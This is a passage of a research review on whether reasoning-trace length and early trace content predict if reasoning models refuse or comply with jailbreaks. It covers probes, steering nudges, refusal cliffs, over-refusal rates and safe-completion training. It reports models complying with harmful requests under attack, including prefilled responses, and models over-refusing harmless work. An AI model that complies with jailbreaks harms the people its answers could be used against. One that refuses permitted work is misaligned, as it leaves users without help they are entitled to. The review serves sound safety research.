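Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either its trace or its answer is unsafe. By that measure, turning thinking on raises the share of unsafe responses by 7 percentage points on average. Counting only the answer reduces the increase to 1.5 points. GLM-4.5-Air is safer with thinking on by either measure.

The ranking also doesn't account for over-refusal. Attack success rate is measured only on harmful prompts, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score. If reasoning simply makes a model more likely to refuse any request, the lower attack success rate will look like an improvement in safety.

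### Thinking on and off in frontier models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports safety tests of the model. It includes over-refusal rates in both modes for a set of difficult but harmless requests, many with long justifications that can look suspicious.

| Model | Default mode | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.95% | 0.71% |
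| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.15% | 4.87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.69% | 5.32% |

Thinking made every model less likely to refuse a harmless request, which is evidence against the idea that it only makes models more suspicious. It more than halved Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate but lowered Opus 4.6's by only 0.04 percentage points. But on an easier set of harmless requests, extended thinking raised Opus 4.5's refusal rate, according to the LessWrong commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*.

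Thinking can make little difference on plainly harmful requests, because Claude models already respond harmlessly to almost all of them. The same commentary gives Opus 4.5's overall rate of harmless responses as 99.78 percent. If that is the average of the two modes, as Anthropic's overall figures for over-refusal are, the gap between them is at most 0.44 points. On the same assumption, Opus 4.6's score of about 99.2 percent allows a gap of up to about 1.5 points. Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.84 percent on a revised set of tests, according to *Section 8*, a summary of part of its system card, which would allow a gap of up to 4.3 points. The actual gaps could be close to zero. By comparison, removing the trace from the DeepSeek models described above changed their safety by tens of points.

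The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares the models with and without the standing instructions they receive in Anthropic's consumer app. These instructions raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to risky requests about disordered eating from 95.7 to 99.4 percent. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, appropriate responses rose from 60 to 94 percent. Neither comparison isolates the effect of thinking, but both show that models with near-perfect scores on simple requests can still have a lot of room to improve elsewhere.

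Differences between models are also larger under attack. When Li and colleagues supplied the opening of each model's response, Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 1.5 to 75.8 percent, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 0.2 percent. Both models can reason before they answer, so the ability to deliberate can't by itself explain the difference.

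## The case that the outcome is settled early, whatever the length

The two arguments above assume that reasoning determines whether a model complies. The third view is that the prompt and the opening of the trace usually settle this, so extra reasoning adds little danger or protection.

### A prediction from the first token

The main evidence comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), which studied four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The prompts included 2,500 harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and 6,750 harmless requests that sound suspicious. The researchers left out easier collections such as AdvBench because the better-trained models already refuse almost everything in them. A final response counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labelled it as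 one.

Ri and colleagues recorded the model's hidden-state activations at the first token of each trace. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these whether the final response would be a refusal, and tested it on prompts not used in training.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. With a single threshold, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant responses) was 76 to 88 percent. AUROC was higher, 0.90 to 0.97, when the researchers pooled harmful and harmless prompts, but the pooled test is easier because a probe can do fairly well on it just by telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

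As a control, they trained a second probe on the text of the first token instead of its hidden state. Its AUROC on the pooled prompts was close to 0.50 for three of the models and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the word itself carries little information. One likely reason is that traces tend to start the same way. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the great majority of responses from two DeepSeek models began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse.

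Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points in the input. The signal was weak through most of the user's request and rose sharply at the end, just before the reasoning started.

These results are easy to overinterpret, because the probe can't tell apart two runs of the same prompt that start alike. A hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so if a model answers a prompt twice and starts both traces with "Okay", the two hidden states are identical. The probe then makes the same prediction for both runs, even if one ends in refusal and the other in compliance. It can still detect which prompts a model tends to refuse.

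A probe can have a high AUROC even when outcomes vary a good deal between runs on the same prompt. Suppose a model refuses half of its prompts nine times out of ten and the other half one time out of ten. A probe that perfectly distinguished the two kinds of prompt would have an AUROC of 0.90, yet a tenth of the runs on each prompt would differ from that prompt's usual outcome.

Being able to predict the outcome early also doesn't show that the reasoning trace has no effect on it. A teacher can predict that a good student will solve a routine problem, but the student still has to work through it to get the answer.

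### Answers from an unfinished trace

To see when the outcome stabilizes, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its natural length. They then drew eight final responses from each prefix. Each prefix gets a score of 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of its eight responses that are refusals. The continuation variance is the average of these scores.

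When seven of the eight responses are refusals, *q* is 0.875 and the score is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. The score ranges from 0 for a unanimous set to 1 for an even split. If a coin toss decided each response, the average score would be 0.875.

Continuation variance was already below 0.2 in all four models when the prefix was only 20 percent of the trace, and it fell further as the prefixes grew. The average would be 0.2 if the continuations split seven to one for slightly under half of the prefixes and were unanimous for the rest. Ri and colleagues conclude that reasoning about safety is more like completing a prefix than revising a decision.

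But the responses seem to have come straight from the shortened trace, with no further reasoning, which makes the result less conclusive. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) helps to explain why. It studies mathematics problems and separates two quantities measurable at any point in a trace. The commitment is the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped there, and the verdict is the probability that its answer will be correct if it continues.

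The answer a model gives when forced to respond immediately can differ greatly from the one it reaches after more reasoning. At 90 points where a small DeepSeek model already had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the answer was wrong and supplying a false one. The model was right only 32 percent of the time when made to answer immediately, but 94 percent of the time when allowed to continue reasoning, almost the same as without the false hint.

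Continuation variance measures how much a model's answers vary when its reasoning is stopped at a given point. A model that always complied when stopped at 20 percent of its trace and always refused at the end would have zero variance at both points, even though its answer had reversed. Low variance therefore can't establish on its own that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

Reversals like that may be uncommon. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the same model had a correct answer and continued from each one four times. At 348 of them, all four continuations kept the answer. In the safety experiments, most shifts in a trace's wording between refusal and compliance also left the outcome unchanged.

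Ri and colleagues also measured compliance at each cut, and it did change with prefix length. Longer prefixes generally made three of the models more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. Making the models reason past their natural stopping point had little effect.

### With and without thinking

Ri and colleagues also compared responses with thinking on and off. They generated 32 responses to each prompt in each mode and labelled the prompt by the majority in that mode. Between 70 and 97 percent of prompts kept the same label across modes, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful.

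That level of agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some models' responses nearly all get the same label. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with about 87 percent of the harmful prompts. If it complied at the same rate with thinking off, but on an unrelated selection of prompts, about 77 percent of the labels would still match (0.87² + 0.13²). At the low end of the range, 30 percent of labels changed, which is hard to call negligible.

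With thinking, no model became both less compliant with harmful requests and less prone to over-refusal. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more compliant overall, and GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious overall. These results are less favourable to deliberation than Anthropic's, in which extended thinking lowered over-refusal in the Claude models on difficult requests. The two sets of results come from very different models, and Ri and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently from the moderately sized ones they tested.

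The DeepSeek models described earlier are an exception. They became far safer without their reasoning traces, so the prompt alone doesn't settle the outcome for them.

### When one sentence decides

In the experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues described earlier, a model's 25 responses to a prompt varied less within each group of five that shared a trace. The table gives the average standard deviations for each model. An even mix of refusals (0) and full compliance (1) would have a standard deviation of 0.5.

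| Model | Responses to the same prompt | Responses from the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Smaller group size explains some of the drop between the columns. If one response in 25 complies fully and the rest refuse, the standard deviation is about 0.2 across all 25 but averages only 0.08 across five groups of five, even if the traces made no difference. Group size can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, where the standard deviation fell by a factor of 15, or prompts where each trace always led to the same outcome. On a request to teach identity theft, for example, two of a DeepSeek model's five traces led to full compliance every time and the other three to refusal every time.

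Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for where in the trace such splits arise. They chose prompts on which a model's responses split almost evenly overall, but responses from the same trace closely agreed, and sampled 32 such prompts for each of two models. They cut each trace after successive sentences and had the model finish the trace and respond, ten times from each cut. Because the model could continue reasoning, this test measures something like Zhou and colleagues' verdict, while Ri and colleagues' test is closer to measuring the commitment.

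In the DeepSeek Llama model, outcomes converged within the first few sentences, and often after the first one. The researchers tested this by supplying different opening sentences and generating 15 completions from each. Small differences in wording had large effects. The table shows average compliance scores for one pair of openings per request.

| Request | Opening treats the task as the model's own | Opening describes someone else's request |
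|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Stealing personal information | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| A hoax website meant to cause panic | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| An eco-terrorism plan | 0.90 | 0.00 |

For identity theft, the compliant opening was about "trying to figure out how someone might" do it, and the refusing one began "someone is asking me how". Some other openings in the first style had scores as low as 0.18, so the pattern isn't strict. But the same sentences had similar effects on the DeepSeek Qwen model, perhaps because both models learned from traces written by DeepSeek R1.

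Opening sentences like these are only around twenty tokens long, so a model may already have written the sentence that mattered within its first 32 tokens. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues could cut DeepSeek traces to that length without much effect on jailbreak success.

For GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, the outcomes on its own 32 selected prompts converged gradually over the trace. OpenAI trained this model with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, while the DeepSeek models learned by imitating finished traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function. They also note that the two models differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

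### How far the two studies agree

Ri and colleagues stress how little the trace matters, while Yamaguchi and colleagues emphasize its importance. Most of their data are compatible, because the first-token probe compares different prompts and the 32-prompt experiment compares different traces for a single prompt.

Both studies include Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' table, these two models have fairly small standard deviations even before the trace is held fixed, so on a typical prompt they reach much the same outcome whatever trace they write. A probe that identifies the prompt should therefore predict the outcome well. The gradual convergence in GPT-OSS-20B comes from a small set of prompts that the researchers selected because the trace affected the outcome, so it doesn't contradict an average over thousands of prompts.

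Some disagreement remains over what a consistent outcome means. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could decide during its trace and still reach the same result every time. The reasoning may therefore determine the outcome even when traces vary little or an early probe succeeds.

The claim that the opening settles the outcome holds best for prompts that a model almost always refuses or almost always answers. It is weakest for borderline prompts, which the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. A warning sign would be most useful for these, since an operator could predict the outcome of the others from the prompt alone.

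Work on other kinds of question has found a similar divide. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied the full-size DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, both much larger than the models in the safety experiments. On easy questions that mostly require recall, a probe could read the final answer from the models' activations long before it was apparent in the text. Stopping early saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on these questions at similar accuracy, compared with up to 30 percent on difficult science questions. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that, across four reasoning tasks, models typically committed to their final answer after a single pivotal step, which need not come at the beginning. If safety decisions follow the same pattern, models would settle blatant requests early, as they do recall questions, and could take longer to settle ambiguous ones.

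### Nudges in the opening steps

If the opening of the reasoning trace has such influence, changing it should change the outcome. Yang, Yu and colleagues tested this on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek models by starting the trace with words about safety. A single token, such as "Safety", reduced attack success on StrongREJECT from 49 to 20 percent in the 7-billion model and from 37 to 4 percent in the 8-billion model. Longer phrases of up to eight tokens were generally no better.

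In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) intervened slightly later, using six open models that take images as well as text. Their method, SafeThink, has a separate model score the safety of the trace at each reasoning step. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink discards the step and inserts the words "Wait, think safely" before the reasoning model tries again.

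SafeThink cut attack success from 63 to 6 percent against LlamaV-o1 on one set of jailbreaks, and from 69 to 6 percent against R1-Onevision on another. The researchers then allowed it to intervene only in the first one, two, three or more reasoning steps. Attack success dropped steeply within the first three steps, often within two, and then levelled off. Once the reasoning had taken a safe direction, it tended to stay safe.

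They also tested whether the models would find a safe continuation without help. They sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step and kept the safest, but in all three models tested, even that one stayed below the threshold. With the reminder in place, two candidates were enough. So under a jailbreak, safe continuations had become very unlikely, but the models could still produce them.

Reminders that didn't mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", failed to bring the reasoning back above the threshold. This makes it less likely that the word "Wait" alone produced the gains Jiang and colleagues saw when they extended reasoning, although they used different models.

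SafeThink shows that an early nudge is enough to change the outcome, but it doesn't show that a late one would fail, because the researchers always started from the first step. Its success also counts against the strongest version of the early-settlement view, that the prompt and the first token fix the outcome, since a few words in the second or third step can reverse it.

Nudges of this kind can also make a model refuse more harmless requests too. Ri and colleagues started traces with a short sentence about thinking of safety first. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, harmful compliance fell from 71 to 31 percent, but over-refusal rose from 21 to 49 percent. Ghosal and colleagues report that R1-Onevision's score on a mathematics benchmark stayed almost unchanged, at 65 percent, but that benchmark doesn't measure over-refusal.

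### Evidence of change later in the trace

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) describe what looks like a last-moment decision. They trained a probe to tell refusals from ordinary answers and applied it to every token of a trace. In models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the trace and then dropped sharply at the final few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. They call this drop the refusal cliff.

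The researchers traced the cliff to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3 percent of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10 percent, which is good evidence that processing at the end of the trace affects the outcome. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4 and the Qwen3 thinking models, had little or no cliff.

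It is less clear that the high score before the cliff represents an intention to refuse, because the probe may partly detect dangerous topics. It was trained on refusals of harmful prompts and ordinary answers from harmless conversations. Yong and Bach's models also recognized requests as harmful while complying with them.

Yang, Yu and colleagues reached an almost opposite result with two of the same DeepSeek models. They used a different measure of refusal, based on the ordinary chat versions of the models, and found that it collapsed at the *first* generated token. Both measures predict something about refusal, and in both studies intervening on the model changed its behavior. But the two can't both directly measure a single decision, and neither alone can establish when the decision occurs.

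A late cliff is also compatible with an early prediction. If the same prompts reliably trigger the cliff, a probe at the first token could learn to recognize those prompts, even though the processing that produces the harmful answer happens at the end.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), Chan, Yong and Bach trained probes on unfinished traces from S1.1-7B, one of the models in the self-jailbreaking study. Before the reasoning ended, the probes could predict whether the final response would be safe. Their accuracy depended on how much of the trace they were given and how far ahead they had to predict, which suggests that this model's trace adds information as it continues.

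*Beyond a Single Direction*, by Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), tested whether an existing trace helps sustain a refusal. They took 100 harmful requests that the DeepSeek Llama model refused and altered its activations to push it toward compliance. The model then complied with 39 percent of the requests when its original trace was kept and 70 percent when the trace was removed, so the text of the trace had been reinforcing the refusal. When the model wrote a new trace with its activations altered in the same way, compliance rose to 94 percent. With the new traces but unaltered activations, the model still complied with 48 percent of the requests.

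These figures describe one model under artificial pressure, but they show that a reasoning trace can influence the outcome as well as record it. That influence could settle the outcome early, because once a trace leans toward refusal, each further sentence about the harm makes a reversal less likely.

Outcomes may also settle early because of how models are currently trained. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) gave 1,000 harmful prompts to Olmo-3-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen3 models. Most traces contained little harmful reasoning, but when a trace did become harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

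Kim and Kumar then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, with separate rewards for its reasoning trace and its final answer. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the trace for exploring harmful ideas, up to a limit, and the answer for being safe. SEAR learned to consider how it might carry out a request and then refuse. It refused harmless requests less often, for its level of safety, than comparable open models.

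### What early settlement implies about length

If the first part of a reasoning trace determines whether the model complies, the length of the rest can't cause that outcome. The outcome may still affect the length, because the model has to plan an answer if it complies but has little left to work out if it refuses.

Suppose the first 100 tokens of a model's reasoning determine whether it will refuse a prompt or give a harmful answer. If it then writes another 100 tokens before each refusal and another 800 before each harmful answer, length predicts the outcome perfectly without having caused it. If it writes another 400 tokens in both cases, length doesn't help predict the outcome. Both patterns are consistent with the outcome being settled early, so early settlement alone doesn't make length uninformative.

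The prompt could also affect length and outcome separately. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a model's activations to predict how many thinking tokens it would write, before it had written any. On mathematics problems, the correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 across a range of models. They also found a direction in the activations that was stronger for harder problems. Weakening it shortened the reasoning trace but did not change the length of the final answer.

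Harmful requests may not work in the same way, since much of that correlation probably reflects how hard the problems were. If they do, a model's state at the end of the prompt could contain both a forecast of its answer and a rough plan for how long to think. Length would then be a delayed and noisy sign of what is already in the activations, but it could still be useful to someone who can see the token count and not the activations.

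Zhou and colleagues show that longer reasoning can accompany worse outcomes without causing them. Among the DeepSeek traces still running, accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that continued became more accurate, which added 8.5 points, but traces with correct answers tended to finish early and leave the group, which subtracted 16.8 points. The rate of harmful compliance could rise with length for the same reason.

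If the outcome is settled early, lengthening or shortening a trace after its opening should change little. Wu, Xiang and colleagues found that forced length made little difference to refusals of harmful requests, and Ri and colleagues found the same when they forced extra reasoning. The DeepSeek models are again the exception, because what happens after the opening still affects their results. Extended thinking made them safer in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. When Yin and colleagues cut DeepSeek traces short, the refusal cliff shrank and the models refused more often.

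Whether natural length predicts compliance depends on what a model does after the outcome is settled, and training can change that. SEAR may spend much of its trace on a harmful plan before it refuses, so a long trace would be weak evidence that it was about to comply. In a model that refuses as soon as it recognizes a harmful request, a trace of the same length would be much stronger evidence, even if the decision to comply came in the first sentence.

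## Do token counts separate refusals from harmful compliance?

The simplest test of length as a warning sign is to let models reason until they stop, label the final responses, and compare the lengths of the reasoning traces before refusals and before harmful compliance. Few researchers have published this comparison with thinking and response tokens counted separately. Most of the figures come from Failure-First, which has made the comparison several times with conflicting results.

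### The withdrawn claim about thinking tokens

By the time of its re-analysis, Failure-First had expanded its collection to 132,416 results from 236 models. The analysis of reasoning length used 137 of those results, 72 compliant responses and 65 refusals, from about five reasoning models. Reasoning traces averaged 1,129 tokens before compliance and 1,110 before refusal. The AUROC was 0.503, where chance is 0.5. The project withdrew its claim that models think for longer before they comply.

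Failure-First's reports give different values for the withdrawn figure. The re-analysis puts it at 75 percent more thinking before compliance, which matches the original averages, while *VerbosityGuard* puts it at 106 percent. The effect size also varies, with a Cohen's d of 0.374 in the original article and 0.522 cited in *Corpus Pattern Mining*. Different selections of results could explain the mismatch.

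*VerbosityGuard* attributes the original claim to a smaller sample with different grading, but the sample is unlikely to have been smaller. Failure-First originally reported a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, meaning a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. With a modest effect of 0.374, a p-value that low probably requires a thousand results or more, several times the number in the re-analysis.

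Grading errors are a more plausible explanation. The project uses a language model's verdict where it has one and keyword matching otherwise. Wedd reports that the two methods barely agree, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.1, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When language models rechecked responses that keyword matching had labelled as compliance, they confirmed only 20 percent. Keyword matching also tends to mistake long, structured responses for compliance, which can create a length gap where none exists.

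But *Corpus Pattern Mining* did find a gap, using the same labelling rule on a collection of the same size. The two results must therefore differ for some other reason, most likely the choice of models and prompts.

### What 137 results can rule out

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. For a signal no better than guessing, the standard error of the AUROC is

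√((*m* + *n* + 1) / 12*mn*),

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of compliant responses and refusals. With 72 and 65, it is about 0.05. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.503 therefore runs from roughly 0.41 to 0.60.

The original effect size corresponds to an AUROC of very roughly 0.60, so the re-analysis only just excludes it. If the true AUROC were 0.60, a sample of this size would have had about a 55 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result. An 80 percent chance would require around 120 cases of each kind.

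Smaller effects take many more cases to detect. The gap in *Corpus Pattern Mining* implies an AUROC of about 0.54, assuming the token counts were as spread out as in the original figures. We would need roughly 800 cases of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. The formula also treats every result as independent, but these results came from only about five models, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

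The next table shows the re-analysis alongside the project's other counts of thinking tokens. Two of those counts come from a study of whether models mention harm in their traces. Their averages combine the subgroups that Failure-First published and include partial answers as compliance.

| Count | Before compliance | Before refusal | Results (compliance / refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 1,288 | 737 | Not stated |
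| *Corpus Pattern Mining* | 951 | 744 | 444 / 347 |
| Mentions of harm, first version | 922 | 703 | 1,620 / 443 |
| Mentions of harm, second version | 1,160 | 749 | 801 / 574 |
| Re-analysis | 1,129 | 1,110 | 72 / 65 |

The counts draw on overlapping data, so the agreement among four of them is weaker evidence than it seems. In the table, the re-analysis has an ordinary average for compliance, but its refusals followed traces about 50 percent longer than in any other count. Perhaps its few models happen to reason at length before refusing, and the gap could reappear with a different selection of models.

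The harm study's results depend heavily on how the traces are labeled. Both versions cover 2,554 traces, but the first, in the Failure-First report, counts 1,620 as ending in full or partial compliance, while the second counts only 801. The gap in thinking tokens is 219 in the first version and 411 in the second. According to the Failure-First report, some prompts combine a harmless request with a harmful one. A model that answers the harmless part and declines the rest may still be labeled "compliance".

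In the second version, Failure-First also separated traces by whether they contained words of concern, such as "harmful" or "must refuse". The table gives average thinking tokens.

| Trace | Compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Contains words of concern | 1,302 | 588 |
| Contains none | 1,086 | 1,001 |

Most of the difference comes from traces that contain words of concern, and the averages are close in the rest. If this pattern is real, thinking token counts might be useful to someone who can also search the trace's text, but much less useful to someone who sees only the count. The pattern may not hold widely, because about 60 percent of the traces came from two very small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters.

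Another result is hard to reconcile with the null. Failure-First separately labels responses that are phrased as refusals but contain the harmful content. Wedd reports that their thinking-token counts are statistically indistinguishable from those for open compliance and differ significantly from those for genuine refusals. In *Corpus Pattern Mining*, 61 such responses averaged 1,007 thinking tokens. The re-analysis omitted this category.

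*VerbosityGuard* proposes that the complexity of the problem determines the length of the trace, and that the model decides whether to comply only afterwards, as it writes the answer. The second claim conflicts with the evidence that the opening of a trace often settles whether the model complies, but the first could still be true.

The counts suggest that the number of thinking tokens is at best a weak signal of harmful compliance. They don't support the strong claim Failure-First originally made, but they are too few and too inconsistent to show that length is useless.

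### Response tokens

Final response length separates refusals from compliance somewhat better. Across 1,751 results from 51 models, Failure-First found that compliant responses averaged 1,356 tokens and refusals averaged 857. Response length had an AUROC of 0.651, with a confidence interval of 0.626 to 0.677. For the reasoning models alone, the AUROC was 0.636, and adding thinking tokens to the count did not change it.

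This gap also appears without keyword grading, which could have inflated it. In a separate analysis of only the responses graded by a language model, Failure-First found medians of 858 tokens for compliance and 434 for refusals.

It is less clear what the project counted as a response. It took token counts from the data that providers return with each answer, and some providers include the reasoning trace in their output totals. In *Corpus Pattern Mining*, refusals by reasoning models averaged 1,227 response tokens, or about 900 words, which is very long for a refusal. If those totals include the trace, the visible text averaged about 480 tokens for refusals and 1,080 for compliance. The proportional gap would then be larger than the one between the published averages.

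The average compliant response was longer than the average refusal for all nine providers that Failure-First compared, but the paper overstates the evidence when it calls this direction universal. For models listed under Qwen and Meta, the AUROC was slightly below 0.5, so a randomly chosen compliant response was, if anything, more likely to be shorter than a randomly chosen refusal. A few very long responses can raise the average even when this is the case. Both providers also had fewer than 20 compliant responses, which is below the project's own minimum.

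Counting characters across the full collection reverses the result, with an average of 333 characters for compliance and 1,006 for refusals. Failure-First attributes this mainly to 7,893 short compliant responses from models deliberately stripped of their safety training. However, excluding those responses barely changed the ratio, and the project then points to compressed Qwen models that also give short answers. Which kind of response looks longer can therefore depend on which models a collection includes.

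### Different styles of refusal

The pooled figures hide large differences between models. Failure-First compared 12 models that each had at least ten refusals and ten compliant responses, for a total of 832 results. For each model, it divided the median length of its compliant responses by the median length of its refusals. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Compliance length ÷ refusal length | Results (compliance / refusal) |
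|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.56 | 22 / 30 |
| Nemotron 30B | 9.66 | 29 / 34 |
| Mistral Large | 3.83 | 23 / 49 |
| Llama 70B, paid service | 3.27 | 54 / 81 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.15 | 33 / 54 |
| Llama 70B, free service | 1.08 | 46 / 27 |
| LFM 1.2B | 0.86 | 32 / 29 |
| Devstral 24B | 0.52 | 11 / 19 |

Seven of the 12 models had significantly longer compliant responses after correction for multiple tests. The two ratios below 1 were not significant, so they may be due to chance. A model's parameter count did not predict its ratio.

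Failure-First attributes this to developers teaching their models different ways of refusing. OpenAI's models tend to decline in a single sentence, so almost any substantive answer is many times longer. Devstral refuses by explaining at some length why a request is harmful, but it may give only code or data when it complies, so its refusals can be longer than its compliant responses.

The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Llama 70B appears twice, once on a free service and once on a paid one, and its ratios differ threefold. Its style of refusing should not change that much between services. The two sets of results may come from different prompts, or the services may run the model with different settings.

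The ratio of 31 for GPT-OSS-120B also needs care because it compares medians, which a large number of one-line refusals can pull very low. *VerbosityGuard* uses averages and reports a ratio of about 5 for the same model. The model's AUROC was 0.887, the highest in that analysis, so response length does separate most of its refusals from compliance. DeepSeek R1, whose long traces inspired much of the original argument, shows little difference in response length between refusals and compliance.

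### Safe completions make safe answers longer

Refusals are short partly because of how models are trained, and some developers have begun to train them differently. OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the weakness of this approach with a request for technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutral version but used eight words to refuse a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

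OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, describes a different kind of training that the company used for both the chat and reasoning versions of GPT-5. In response to the neutral version of the prompt, GPT-5 declined to give the details but continued for about 160 words. It referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment, and offered to draft a checklist.

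The method builds on deliberative alignment. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering directly, giving only high-level guidance, and refusing with a brief reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, two other models then score each final response from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*.

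A clearly dangerous answer has an *s* of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have an *s* of 1 but an *h* of only 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.1. An equally safe response that withholds the dangerous details and offers useful alternatives might have an *h* of 0.6 and a reward of 0.6. The formula doesn't reward length, but giving reasons and alternatives takes more words than a bare refusal.

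Yuan and colleagues tested the new method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a comparison where only the safety training differed, it raised the helpfulness of safe responses to malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale, where a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with useful alternatives can score 3.

The unsafe answers were also less harmful in a test on biological risks, where 14.7 percent of those from GPT-5's reasoning version were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. Unsafe answers with less detail may also be shorter. If so, safe-completion training narrows the length gap from both sides, though Yuan and colleagues didn't measure length.

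*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work by other researchers that also encourages models to explain refusals and suggest safer options. Its own method adjusts a model's activations to produce such responses while preserving the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers. As these approaches spread, response length is likely to become a less reliable sign of compliance. The change is uneven even within OpenAI, since GPT-OSS-120B still refuses very briefly in Failure-First's data.

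No published study appears to report thinking tokens for safe completions as a separate category, so their effect on reasoning length is unknown. A model might need a longer trace to work out which details to leave out and what to offer instead. But the two scoring models assess only the final response, so the training doesn't directly favor longer reasoning. In one of OpenAI's training examples, a user asks about walking out of a shop with unpaid earbuds. The trace is under 50 words, and the answer, which explains the refusal and suggests saving up, is about 65.

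The gap in the evidence matters because safe completions are often the right response to ambiguous requests. If they do require long traces, an alarm based on thinking tokens would flag careful answers as dangerous, as it did with trace B in the earlier worked example.

Partial answers are the closest available substitute, though by definition they include some harmful help. In the re-analysis, 421 partial answers averaged 941 response tokens, much closer to the average for refusals than for full compliance. Their thinking token counts were also closer to those of refusals, both in the original figures and in *Corpus Pattern Mining*. On average, partial answers were considerably shorter than full ones, although warnings and disclaimers may lengthen individual partial answers, as *VerbosityGuard* suggests.

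### Evidence from other researchers

Studies outside Failure-First provide indirect evidence. *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking* (2025) found that whether longer outputs were safer depended on the attack. They were safer under ArtPrompt, which hides words in pictures made of text characters, and under DRA, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. They were less safe when the attacker used a cipher or switched to another language.

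Those opposite relations could cancel out when averaged, so a mixed collection of jailbreaks, like Failure-First's, might show no overall difference in length even if length were informative for each type of attack. But the DeepSeek study measured total output, and thinking made up a smaller share of the longer outputs, so the answers rather than the thinking could account for much of what it found. Jiang and colleagues' finding that unsafe responses were longer has the same limitation.

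*RAPO* (2026), a study of safety training, reports thinking-token counts by prompt set rather than by outcome. It also reports the share of the trace that was about safety, which was significantly higher before refusals than before successful jailbreaks and fell as the attacks became more complex. Two traces of equal length can therefore differ greatly in how much of their reasoning concerns safety, which a token count doesn't measure.

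Another complication is that responses to harmless prompts can be longer than responses to harmful ones. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found this consistently when Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated responses, including reasoning, to both kinds of prompt, and it attributes the extra length to more detailed reasoning. A comparison restricted to adversarial prompts, such as Failure-First's, leaves out these long but harmless traces.

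A much better test is possible. Ri and colleagues labelled final responses to 2,500 harmful prompts for each of four open models, and their code is public. Their data would allow refusals and compliance to be compared within one model at a time. Even if a model refused only 300 prompts and complied with the other 2,200, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.018, roughly a third of that in Failure-First's re-analysis. That would be small enough to detect an AUROC of 0.55 fairly reliably.

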